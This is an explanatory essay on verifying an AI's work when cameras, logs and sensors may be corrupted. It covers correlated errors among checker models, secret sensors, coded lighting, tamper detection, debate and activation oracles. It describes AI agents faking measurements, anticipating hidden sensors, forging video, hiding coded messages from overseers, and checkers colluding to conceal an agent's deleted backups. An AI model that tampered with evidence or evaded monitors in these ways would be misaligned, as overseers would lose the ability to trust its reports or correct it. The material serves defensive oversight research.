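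The attack is still difficult in practice. An attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and equipment failures, and has to reach meters that are often behind fences. Experienced operators may also notice something odd. However, *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) cites an experiment in which such an attack shifted the output of state-of-the-art control software by more than 50 per cent without triggering an alarm.

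The defence is to protect a set of meters that could determine the state on their own. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that this is necessary and sufficient. In the example, any two of the three meters are enough. If only meter 1 is secure, an attacker can choose $c=(0,2)$ and produce the readings 3, 3 and 0, which also fit.

A full set needs as many meters as there are unknowns, which can mean several hundred in a large grid. Bi and Zhang prove that a company can instead protect one part of the state by securing enough meters to determine that part without the others. Securing meter 1, for instance, protects $x_1$. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard, but their approximate method took seconds on a 300-node grid where an exact method might take days.

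A coding agent that can edit the program, the tests and the log can make them all agree, so an overseer who finds no contradiction among ten documents the agent controls has learned little. The overseer would do better to work out which evidence could answer the question by itself, and make sure the agent can't change that evidence. For example, when a robot repairs a valve, one pressure gauge behind the valve that the robot can't tamper with may be more useful than ten cameras whose footage it can edit.

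### Two frozen sensors and a working one

A false majority can also form without an attacker. On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board took off from Bilbao. It had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Two of them stuck at similar values as the plane climbed, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, the German air accident investigator. The manufacturer concluded that the two sensors had frozen.

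The flight computers used those two sensors because their readings agreed. The readings wrongly indicated that the plane was close to stalling, so the software pushed the nose down when the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot. The plane was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. About a minute into the descent, the computers rejected the third sensor, which was working, because its readings differed too much from those of the other two.

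The captain levelled off by pulling back hard on the controls and had to keep pulling. The crew texted technicians on the ground, who also suspected the third sensor at first. The crew switched off the unit that processed its data, but nothing changed. The technicians then looked at all three values and suggested the first two sensors might have frozen. Switching off the unit for one of those two restored normal handling, and the plane landed safely. A later rule on the US Department of Transportation's website requires airlines to replace certain sensors on this family of aircraft.

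### What a shared fault does to the odds

This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or attack corrupts several supposedly independent channels together. Suppose three channels each fail 5 per cent of the time, independently. The chance that at least two are wrong at once is

$$3\times0.05^2\times0.95+0.05^3=0.00725$$

or 0.725 per cent. Now add a shared fault that corrupts all three channels 2 per cent of the time:

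$$0.02+0.98\times0.00725\approx0.027$$

The risk of a false majority rises to about 2.7 per cent, nearly four times as high. Adding two channels with the same shared fault would reduce it only to 2.1 per cent, while keeping three channels and halving the chance of the shared fault would reduce it to 1.7 per cent.

Three cameras around a loading bay may have separate lenses, cables and power supplies but feed one AI model, which decides what to report. If the model fails to recognise a worker crouching under a tarpaulin, it may miss the worker from all three angles. The 2 per cent in the calculation could be the share of scenes that the model misreads in this way. Sending the overseer unprocessed video from one camera would add a channel that doesn't depend on the model, though somebody would have to watch it.

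An organisation can look for shared faults by listing what its channels have in common. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, groups components for this kind of analysis if they have a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For cameras, the list should also include software updates, the network, administrator accounts and any AI agent with access to the footage.

Testing can reveal connections that aren't on the list. If two channels each miss 5 per cent of faults, and do so independently, about two or three of 1,000 staged faults should get past both. If 20 get past both, the channels probably share a weakness. Staged faults can't measure how the channels would behave under a deliberate attack.

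### Do different AI models fail separately?

Replacing the single model with three from different companies would help less than if the three models' errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

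Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, express this kind of overlap as an effective number of independent judges. For $N$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the number is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Ten copies of one small model had a correlation (ρ) of about 0.70, so they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. An unlimited number of copies would be equivalent to only $1/\rho$ judges, also about 1.4. Different models had a correlation of about 0.40, so ten of them were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

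Training on preferences was one cause. In one family of models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. This kind of training, which can also teach a model to please its judges, may therefore make models less useful as checks on one another.

The questions in this study were about popular misconceptions, which may have made the errors more alike than they would be on other questions. The formula describes ordinary errors, so it can't show how many models an attacker could fool with one altered picture.

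Newer models show a similar pattern when they interpret images and video. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 tasks that people find easy, such as judging whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People answered 93.1 per cent correctly and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, 53.6 per cent. The researchers sorted the failures into eleven causes, such as overlooking a decisive detail. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80 per cent of the failures had the same cause. The models didn't necessarily make identical mistakes, because two models can overlook the same detail and still give different answers. But an overseer can't learn from that disagreement which detail they both missed.

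*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting companies or model families may overstate diversity, and that an audit should measure how the models behave. Staged faults would also be useful for this measurement.

### Sensors the AI was not trained on

An organisation can also try to keep a channel secret from the AI. In ARC's vault problem, a camera may keep showing a diamond after a thief has taken it. The developer could install a second sensor on a separate circuit and leave its readings out of the AI's training data. The AI may have learned to make the camera show a diamond, but its training has never rewarded it for faking the second sensor's readings. If the sensors disagree, the developer learns that something went wrong.

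Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, objects to this in the center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"). A capable model may notice the second sensor or infer that it exists from the developer's past behavior. It doesn't need to be right about every sensor, because it can allow for any that might be there.

One reply is to install the sensor only after training, so that training can't teach the AI anything about that particular sensor. The developer can also remove records of similar installations from the training data. But a model that knows much about modern life will know that people hide cameras, and removing that knowledge without damaging the model's other abilities would be hard.

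How much a secret sensor helps depends on how likely the AI is to have planned for it. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI has tampered with the main camera, and a 30 per cent chance that an AI that tampered would also have fooled the hidden sensor. If the hidden sensor shows nothing wrong, the chance of tampering falls to 3.2 per cent. If an AI that tampered would always have fooled the hidden sensor too, the chance stays at 10 per cent.

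An AI that is unsure where the sensors are may also decide not to tamper. That prevents harm for now, but the overseer can't tell whether the AI would behave as well if it were sure nobody was watching.

A secret sensor also becomes less useful if the developer adjusts the AI every time the sensor reveals a problem, because the adjustments gradually train the AI to pass that sensor's checks too. The developer would then need a new secret sensor, just as a teacher needs new exam questions once students have seen the old ones.

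An AI has no chance to tamper beforehand with a sensor that arrives after the event, but such a sensor can detect only what the event left behind. Christiano imagines tiny machines that replace the objects in a room with copies and fake the result of almost any test. If people ask an AI to design the test, the test might create false evidence. Christiano argues that such failures are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

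### Challenges placed in the scene

An overseer can test a channel by changing something unpredictably and checking that the change appears. For example, a lamp beside the valve could turn on or off at random once a second for 20 seconds. An old recording would have about a one in a million chance of matching the pattern.

Checking for the lamp's flashes works against old recordings but not necessarily against live forgeries. Software that alters the video can detect the flashes in the original footage and add them to the false picture. A strict time limit can help if forged video takes longer to arrive than genuine video, but variable network delays make such a limit impractical on many connections.

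*Coded lighting* makes video harder to forge. In a version that researchers at Cornell University demonstrated in 2025, lamps flicker slightly in a secret pattern that looks like ordinary noise. Any camera in the room records the flicker, so the method works even with cameras the overseer doesn't control. Someone who knows a lamp's pattern can recover from the video a rough picture of the scene as that lamp lit it. If somebody has added or replaced an object in the video, the video won't match the recovered picture.

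An AI that processes the unedited video could try to work out the pattern and add it to a forgery. With several lamps, the forgery would also have to reproduce the light and shadows from each one. But coded lighting can't expose a physical fake, such as a painted replica of the valve, because the lamps light the replica too.

A *cryptographic tag* can help the overseer detect replicas. A small chip on the valve holds a secret key. The overseer's device sends the chip a random number, and the chip combines it with the key and returns the result. Without the key, an AI can't produce the right answer, but it could pass the question to the genuine tag somewhere else. Timing the reply limits how far away that tag can be. Radio signals travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if the reply arrives one microsecond after the question, the tag is at most 150 metres away.

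A correct answer shows that the tag is nearby, but somebody may have moved it to another valve, or the valve may have cracked since the tag was attached. Attaching the tag is therefore the weakest step. If the repair robot attaches it, the overseer depends on the robot for the fact that the tag should verify.

The overseer can also test the machinery directly. Closing the valve for a randomly chosen minute should lower the pressure downstream, and a gauge that replays old readings would not show the drop. This tests whether the valve works, which may matter more than how it looks, but it interrupts the plant. An AI that controls the gauge and knows about the closure could still fake the drop.

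### Sending somebody to look

A person who walks up to the valve without a headset no longer depends on the camera, the network or the AI's report. The visit should be unannounced, or the AI may fix the problem first. Secrecy can be difficult if the AI manages calendars, travel bookings or door passes. A person can draw the date from a hat and keep it from anyone who uses those systems.

One visit is enough to catch a lasting falsehood, such as a claim that the robot replaced a valve when it didn't. Brief problems are much harder to catch. If a robot disables its safety guard 5 per cent of the time, an overseer would need 45 visits at random moments to have a 90 per cent chance of seeing the guard disabled.

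The checks also differ in what they cost.

| Check | Cost of setting it up | Cost of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Another camera | Separate power, network and software | More footage to review |
| Protected meter | Guards, sealed housing or a secure connection | Maintenance by trusted staff |
| Secret sensor | Keeping it out of records and training data | Some secrecy lost whenever people act on what it shows |
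| Coded lighting | Special lamps and a safe place for the code | Checking the video against the code |
| Cryptographic tag | Supervised fitting of every tag | Almost nothing per check, plus replacements |
| Unannounced visit | Trained staff with access | Travel, working time and perhaps a halted machine |

An overseer can combine an easy check that runs all the time with a more demanding one that happens rarely. For example, a tag could respond every minute, and a person could visit once a month and whenever the tag fails to respond. The visits would also show whether somebody had moved the tag.

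### What nobody can go and see

An overseer can't verify some facts by visiting in person. A person who opens a server sees chips and cables but not the contents of its memory. Reading the memory requires software or a probe, and either one is another mediator. The overseer can have an independent computer calculate a hash of the installed program and compare it with the hash of the approved version. This shows whether the approved program is installed, but not what it is doing.

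Distance causes a similar problem. A person can get to a warehouse in an hour, but needs days to get to an undersea pipeline and may be unable to reach a satellite. By the time anyone arrives, a brief event will have left only traces.

Some processes are too fast for a person to watch. A trading program can place and cancel an order in less than a millisecond, while a person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a simple signal. The overseer can only inspect a recording afterward or check lasting consequences that the AI doesn't control, such as the balance that a separate bank reports.

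### Instruments the host could alter

Nuclear arms inspectors have long had to check the contents of objects they can't see inside. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors in the Soviet Union used neutron detectors to confirm that a sealed canister held a permitted missile with one warhead rather than a banned type with three. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, also let inspectors use radiation detectors to confirm that objects the host country called non-nuclear contained no nuclear material.

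Measuring an actual warhead is more delicate because detailed readings could reveal its design. Engineers have therefore built detectors with an *information barrier*, which hides the measurement and shows only a green or red light. The host fears that the device will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that the host has wired it to show green whatever it measures.

Choosing at random helps the inspector. Suppose the host supplies ten identical detectors, and the inspector picks one to use on the warhead and five others to take apart. If the host has altered one detector, the inspector has a 10 per cent chance of using it and a 50 per cent chance of finding it among the five. Altering more doesn't help the host. With two altered detectors, the chance that the inspector uses one without finding the other falls to 8.9 per cent.

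This calculation assumes that the inspector would recognise an altered detector, which is difficult with modern chips. Researchers at Princeton University have built a prototype around a 1970s processor. The processor is simple enough to examine thoroughly, and its makers are unlikely to have planned for its use in arms control.

Another approach avoids the secret reading. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed that the host secretly load each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same known total. The inspector would see only the totals, which would reveal nothing about the design. The inspector would randomly assign the sets of detectors to the warheads, so a host who loaded a set to suit a fake would risk having it used on a genuine warhead.

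Arms control offers only a partial precedent. Inspectors have routinely used simple neutron detectors, but countries have tried information barriers only in research and joint exercises. No treaty has yet relied on information barriers to verify that warheads were dismantled. The two sides in arms control also have similar expertise, whereas an AI might understand an instrument better than the people who inspect it.

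An organisation that oversees its own AI has one advantage over nuclear inspectors, because it usually has no reason to hide the full reading from its overseer. It can also select equipment at random, as the inspectors do. For example, staff could buy ten pressure gauges, take five apart, and draw lots to choose which of the others to install. The AI should have no part in ordering, choosing or testing the gauges.

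## Can other AI systems check what the overseer cannot see?

An overseer who can't look inside a server or read ten million logs can ask another AI system to check them. That system can read the whole record instead of a sample, and compare an agent's report with the log, the code and the camera footage. It can also examine the activations of the model it is checking, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it produces each word. People can't read activations directly, but activations may contain the only trace of a problem.

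Even the best checker sometimes needs more than a model's outputs to detect a problem. Suppose somebody has tampered with a model so that it behaves differently on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of requests. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) proves that after $N$ requests, the probability that a test of the outputs raises an alarm can be at most $N\varepsilon$ higher for the tampered model than for a clean one. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 100,000, the difference after 1,000 requests is at most one percentage point. If the two models' outputs are identical, the difference is zero for any number of requests.

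When one AI system checks another, the overseer still sees only the checker's report, which is also machine-produced. A second checker could review the first, but then the overseer would depend on the second one's report. A checker is also affected by any earlier fault in the information it receives. If an agent wrote its own log, a checker that reads every line still has only the agent's account. Adding more checkers doesn't end this dependence on reports, so somebody has to test a report against a fact they can establish without a checker.

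### Training a model to report what it knows

In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) vault problem, a truthful reporter and one that simulates a human viewer can earn the same score in training. ARC's contest for ways to favour the truthful reporter drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*.

One of the winning proposals, from Sam Marks, was to require the reporter's answers to be continuous. Suppose that in a series of robberies, a thief blocks the camera with a screen showing a film of the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up in the first robbery, half a second in the next, and so on. By the tenth, it goes up between two frames of video, so a viewer would notice nothing. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, so a truthful reporter would give almost the same answers about both. A reporter that simulates a viewer would answer that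 the diamond was gone in the first nine robberies but safe in the tenth. Training could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state has changed only a little.

ARC's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning. A truthful reporter for this predictor would therefore have to change its answers abruptly, so the penalty could favour the simulator. Like the vault problem, this is a worst case, and the penalty might still work on a real model.

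Researchers have since made progress on an easier version of the problem, where they can check the answers. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" to a language model, Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant that talks to users, so it has access to the computation behind the assistant's answers. It learns to predict what the assistant will do with a request, and the researchers check the prediction against several real responses. It also learns to explain the assistant's behaviour when the researchers have secretly instructed the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The observer doesn't see the instruction.

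They then tested the observer on behaviour it had not trained on, including flattery, lying under pressure, cheating on coding tasks and falsely claiming to have run code. The scores below are average AUROC over five tests. This is the measure applied earlier to deepfake detectors, on which guessing scores 50.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 90.7 |
| Assistant trained on general examples of honesty | 86.4 |
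| A different, more capable model reading the transcript | 82.8 |
| Activation oracle | 79.6 |
| Asking the original assistant | 77.6 |

Access to the assistant's own computation seems to matter. Two larger models that were trained on the same questions but did not share the assistant's weights scored only 68.4 and 64.7. However, the result comes from a single model, and the test for cheating had just 40 items. When the methods could reason before answering, the observer only tied with a large outside model that read the transcript.

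This approach works because researchers can rerun an assistant to find out what it did, which they can't do with the vault. The researchers also advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because this could teach it to evade the observer.

An activation oracle, the fourth method in the table, is a model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested whether oracles could, for instance, extract a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), however, describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites safety tests in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. If an oracle reports no deception, the overseer may not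 know whether the model was honest or the oracle can't report deception.

### Training a model to admit faults

A model may know what it did and still lie about it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to change this with very simple training on 770 short conversations, made from 385 school-level questions. The model answered correctly in half of the conversations and incorrectly in the other half. In every conversation, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly.

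After training GPT-4.1 on these conversations, the researchers gave it long tasks with a hidden objective and told it to keep the objective secret. In one task, the model had to book flights for a group of visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, even though its flights cost far more. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The trained version nearly always admitted it, and falsely confessed in at most 1 per cent of the runs that had no hidden objective. By asking further questions, the researchers recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task.

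The training made the model more honest about its objective but no less likely to pursue it. The objective was also written in the model's instructions, so an honest model could report what it had read. A model that acquired a bad habit in training might have nothing comparable to report. Direct questions about a hidden objective worked better than questions about harm.

An interrogator can also write the start of the model's answer and let the model continue, a technique called a prefill attack. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Prefill attacks were among the most effective ways to uncover these secrets. The attacks recovered nothing in the tests by Li and colleagues, but OpenAI's interface allowed only a weaker version, in which the interrogator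 writes an earlier reply instead of the start of the current one.

### Looking for an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection does not require the model to report anything. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* sets out the idea in terms of the vault:

1. Collect cases in which the camera shows the diamond and people are sure that it is really there.
2. Find the internal reason why the model predicts this picture. In a detailed model of physics, the reason might be that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms.
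3. When the model predicts the same picture in a new case, test whether the same reason explains it.

If a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect copy, the picture doesn't change, but the model now predicts a diamond because somebody made an object to look like one. The overseer doesn't have to imagine the trick in advance or understand how it works.

The method needs a precise definition of a "reason", and ARC said it did not yet have an adequate one. ARC also thought finding the reasons inside a real model might be impossible. Unusual reasons can also be good ones. A robot that finds a better way to repair a valve could trigger the alarm as easily as one that fakes the repair, so somebody would still have to investigate.

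In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built the first tests for methods of this kind. Each of their four datasets has a set of trusted examples, in which the measurements are always right, and a larger set, in which the measurements can all indicate success even when the outcome is bad. The detector has to tell real successes from fake ones without any correct labels for the larger set.

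| Dataset | What the detector must decide | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a short program leaves a "diamond" object in a list | The list's greatest shine and hardness, and its printed contents |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really meets its profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank and a review of transactions |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a certain condition | Three features that an edited version should then have |
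| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Its results on several test cases |

In one fake success from the vault dataset, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, while other code falsifies the shine reading and the printed contents.

Several of the best detectors checked the model's activations for signs of tampering. One was trained on cases in which the measurements disagreed, since a failed attempt at tampering often falsifies some measurements and not others. The ceiling for comparison was the performance of a detector trained with the correct labels. On the vault data, the two best methods scored 93 and 91. Roger and colleagues describe the gap to the ceiling inconsistently, saying in one place that four methods came close and in another that none did. On the stories, the ceiling was almost perfect and the best method was far below it. On text properties,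 the best method also fell well short, and on function correctness no method did better than simple baselines.

The method that learned from disagreements failed on one variant of the stories, in which Roger and colleagues added a statement to each story about whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The detector apparently learned to predict what the auditor would find instead of whether tampering had happened. In this way it resembled the human simulator in ARC's vault example.

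The datasets are old and artificial, and no model was trying to evade the detectors. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later tested detectors on more recent but still small models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained the models to answer correctly when a question contained one group of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. The detectors learned from easy questions with the first group of names, then had to recognise the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

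On arithmetic, the best detector for each task scored at least 97.6. On judging the sentiment of a text, the best scores for the two models were 74.1 and 76.0, and the average detector scored close to chance. Earlier versions of the test used only one name for each behaviour. Adding names lowered the scores on many tasks, so some of the earlier success probably came from recognising a name.

### Debate before a human judge

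A different approach uses one AI to challenge another and lets a person decide. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a version called debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers and respond to each other's arguments, and the person picks a winner. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one. In a simpler form called critique, one model gives an answer, a second attacks it, and the first may reply. Kenton and colleagues used critique to train their mathematics model.

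Weaker judges need debate most, because they can't check the answer themselves. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers recruited judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic, and analysed 507 human decisions across their experiments.

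Before reading a debate, 41.3 per cent of judges picked the right answer, and afterwards 57.6 per cent did. Judges who questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for either a right or a wrong answer, did not improve (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after). A confidence-weighted vote among several people who had read a debate gave the best results, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer added nothing to accuracy.

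Even 65 per cent accuracy is far too low for deciding whether to restart a reactor. But the judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, though they made up only 28 per cent of the sample. An organisation could act on confident judgements in low-risk cases and review the rest more closely.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate led to more accurate judgements than a single adviser did, this time on claims about COVID-19. When the adviser disagreed with judges who held mainstream scientific views, the judges' accuracy fell from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent, so one persuasive AI can leave an overseer less accurate than having no AI would.

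Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI gave mixed results. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while the accuracy of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate succeeds only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the arguments instead of just summarising them. When both conditions held, the judge became about as accurate as the critic.

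None of this tests a corrupted observation channel. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the judge had all the evidence the debaters had, and nobody falsified any of it. Two debaters arguing about the same altered video can disagree about what it means without either knowing that the valve in it is fake. Debate is more promising when one debater can point to something the judge can check elsewhere, such as a reading from a protected gauge.

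### Why two checkers may count as little more than one

If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of faults, and do so independently, both miss the same fault only 1 per cent of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, the figure is

$$0.1^2+0.6\times0.1\times0.9=0.064$$

or 6.4 per cent. The second checker then catches only about a third of what the first one missed, instead of nine tenths.

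Real models can be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77, whereas for human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. By the formula for the effective number of judges, three models with that average correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

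Models trained on much the same text can absorb the same misconceptions. That text may also lack examples of a rare fault, so none of the models recognises it. Models from the same company may be even more alike because they may share training methods, human raters and reward models. Kim and colleagues measured some of these effects in 349 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. With other factors held constant, coming from the same company raised this agreement by about seven percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about eight.

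A checker that compares another model's answers with its own also marks a wrong answer as right whenever both made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company as the judge. They recommend measuring each pair of judge and model against known answers.

Different detection methods can overlap as much as different models. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. Detectors that measured how parts of the model affected its answer had less similar results, but a simple combination of the two kinds did no better.

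### Mistakes, conformity and cooperation

Checkers can also agree because they copy one another. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of three copies of one model, judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for judges in the majority. Minority judges primed with the correct general belief changed their answers more often than those primed with the false one. In mixed panels this pattern reversed. A simple precaution is to record each checker's verdict before it sees the others'.

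Deliberate cooperation is different from shared mistakes and conformity. A checker is cooperating with an agent if it notices that the agent deleted a backup and leaves this out to protect the agent, but not if it simply overlooks the deletion. Two models could make quite different mistakes on an exam and still cover for each other, so a low correlation between their errors does not rule out cooperation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* and Kim and colleagues measured only shared errors.

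Training could encourage such cooperation without anyone intending it. In a contest run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), several people proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task. ARC replied that the reporter could hide information in its choice of words. The second AI would learn to read this code, and both would score well even if the answers that people read were false. Limiting the reporter to short, fixed answers makes such a code harder to use but may not eliminate it.

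Roger and colleagues point out that cooperation between the checker and the agent could also make a good average score misleading. If a detector works on ordinary cases but fails whenever the AI attempts something catastrophic, it adds little protection where it matters most. Using different models for the checker and the agent reduces shared mistakes. To discourage cooperation, an organisation can prevent unrecorded communication between them and make sure that neither gains when the other does well.

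### When a checker helps

An overseer who sees unreliable information can't judge an AI checker by whether its report matches that information. If the information is false, the overseer may reject a correct warning because it contradicts what they see.

A checker can still help if the overseer can quickly test its claims against something outside the channel. Suppose a checker reports that an agent never ran the tests it claimed to have run, and points to the place in the log. If separate software recorded the log, the overseer can check that place in a minute, even if finding it by hand would have taken days. A report of no problems gives the overseer no specific place to look. It is also weak evidence that the work is sound, because in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, critics erred mostly by approving wrong answers rather than by inventing objections.

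A random check can sometimes test a reassuring claim too. *SciCheck* (2026) considers a scientist who fabricates part of an AI training run by adding realistic noise to genuine statistics. Detectors that saw only the submitted statistics ranked a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56 per cent of the time. *SciCheck* therefore adds spot-checks of the run. If a fifth of the run is fabricated, and a spot-check always recognises a fabricated segment when it examines one, ten random checks will all miss the fabrication about 11 per cent of the time.

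When nobody can test individual claims, the overseer can rely on the checker's record with planted faults. Suppose 10 per cent of an agent's jobs contain a serious fault, and the checker catches 95 per cent of planted faults and passes 98 per cent of sound jobs. If it catches real faults at the same rate as planted ones, a job it passes has about a 0.6 per cent chance of containing a serious fault. If it catches only half the real faults, the chance is 5.4 per cent. The overseer needs to know the checker's record but doesn't have to judge the evidence in each job. Somebody else must know for certain which faults they planted.

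The planted faults must resemble the real ones. Someone who tested Johnston and colleagues' detectors only on arithmetic would have thought them almost perfect and badly overestimated their performance on sentiment. A checker's test record also goes out of date when the developer changes the agent or the checker, particularly if the agent has trained against the checker's verdicts.

A checker that can tell which faults are planted may report those but not real ones. Planted faults should therefore appear in ordinary work at unpredictable times, and neither the agent nor the checker should have access to the list of them.
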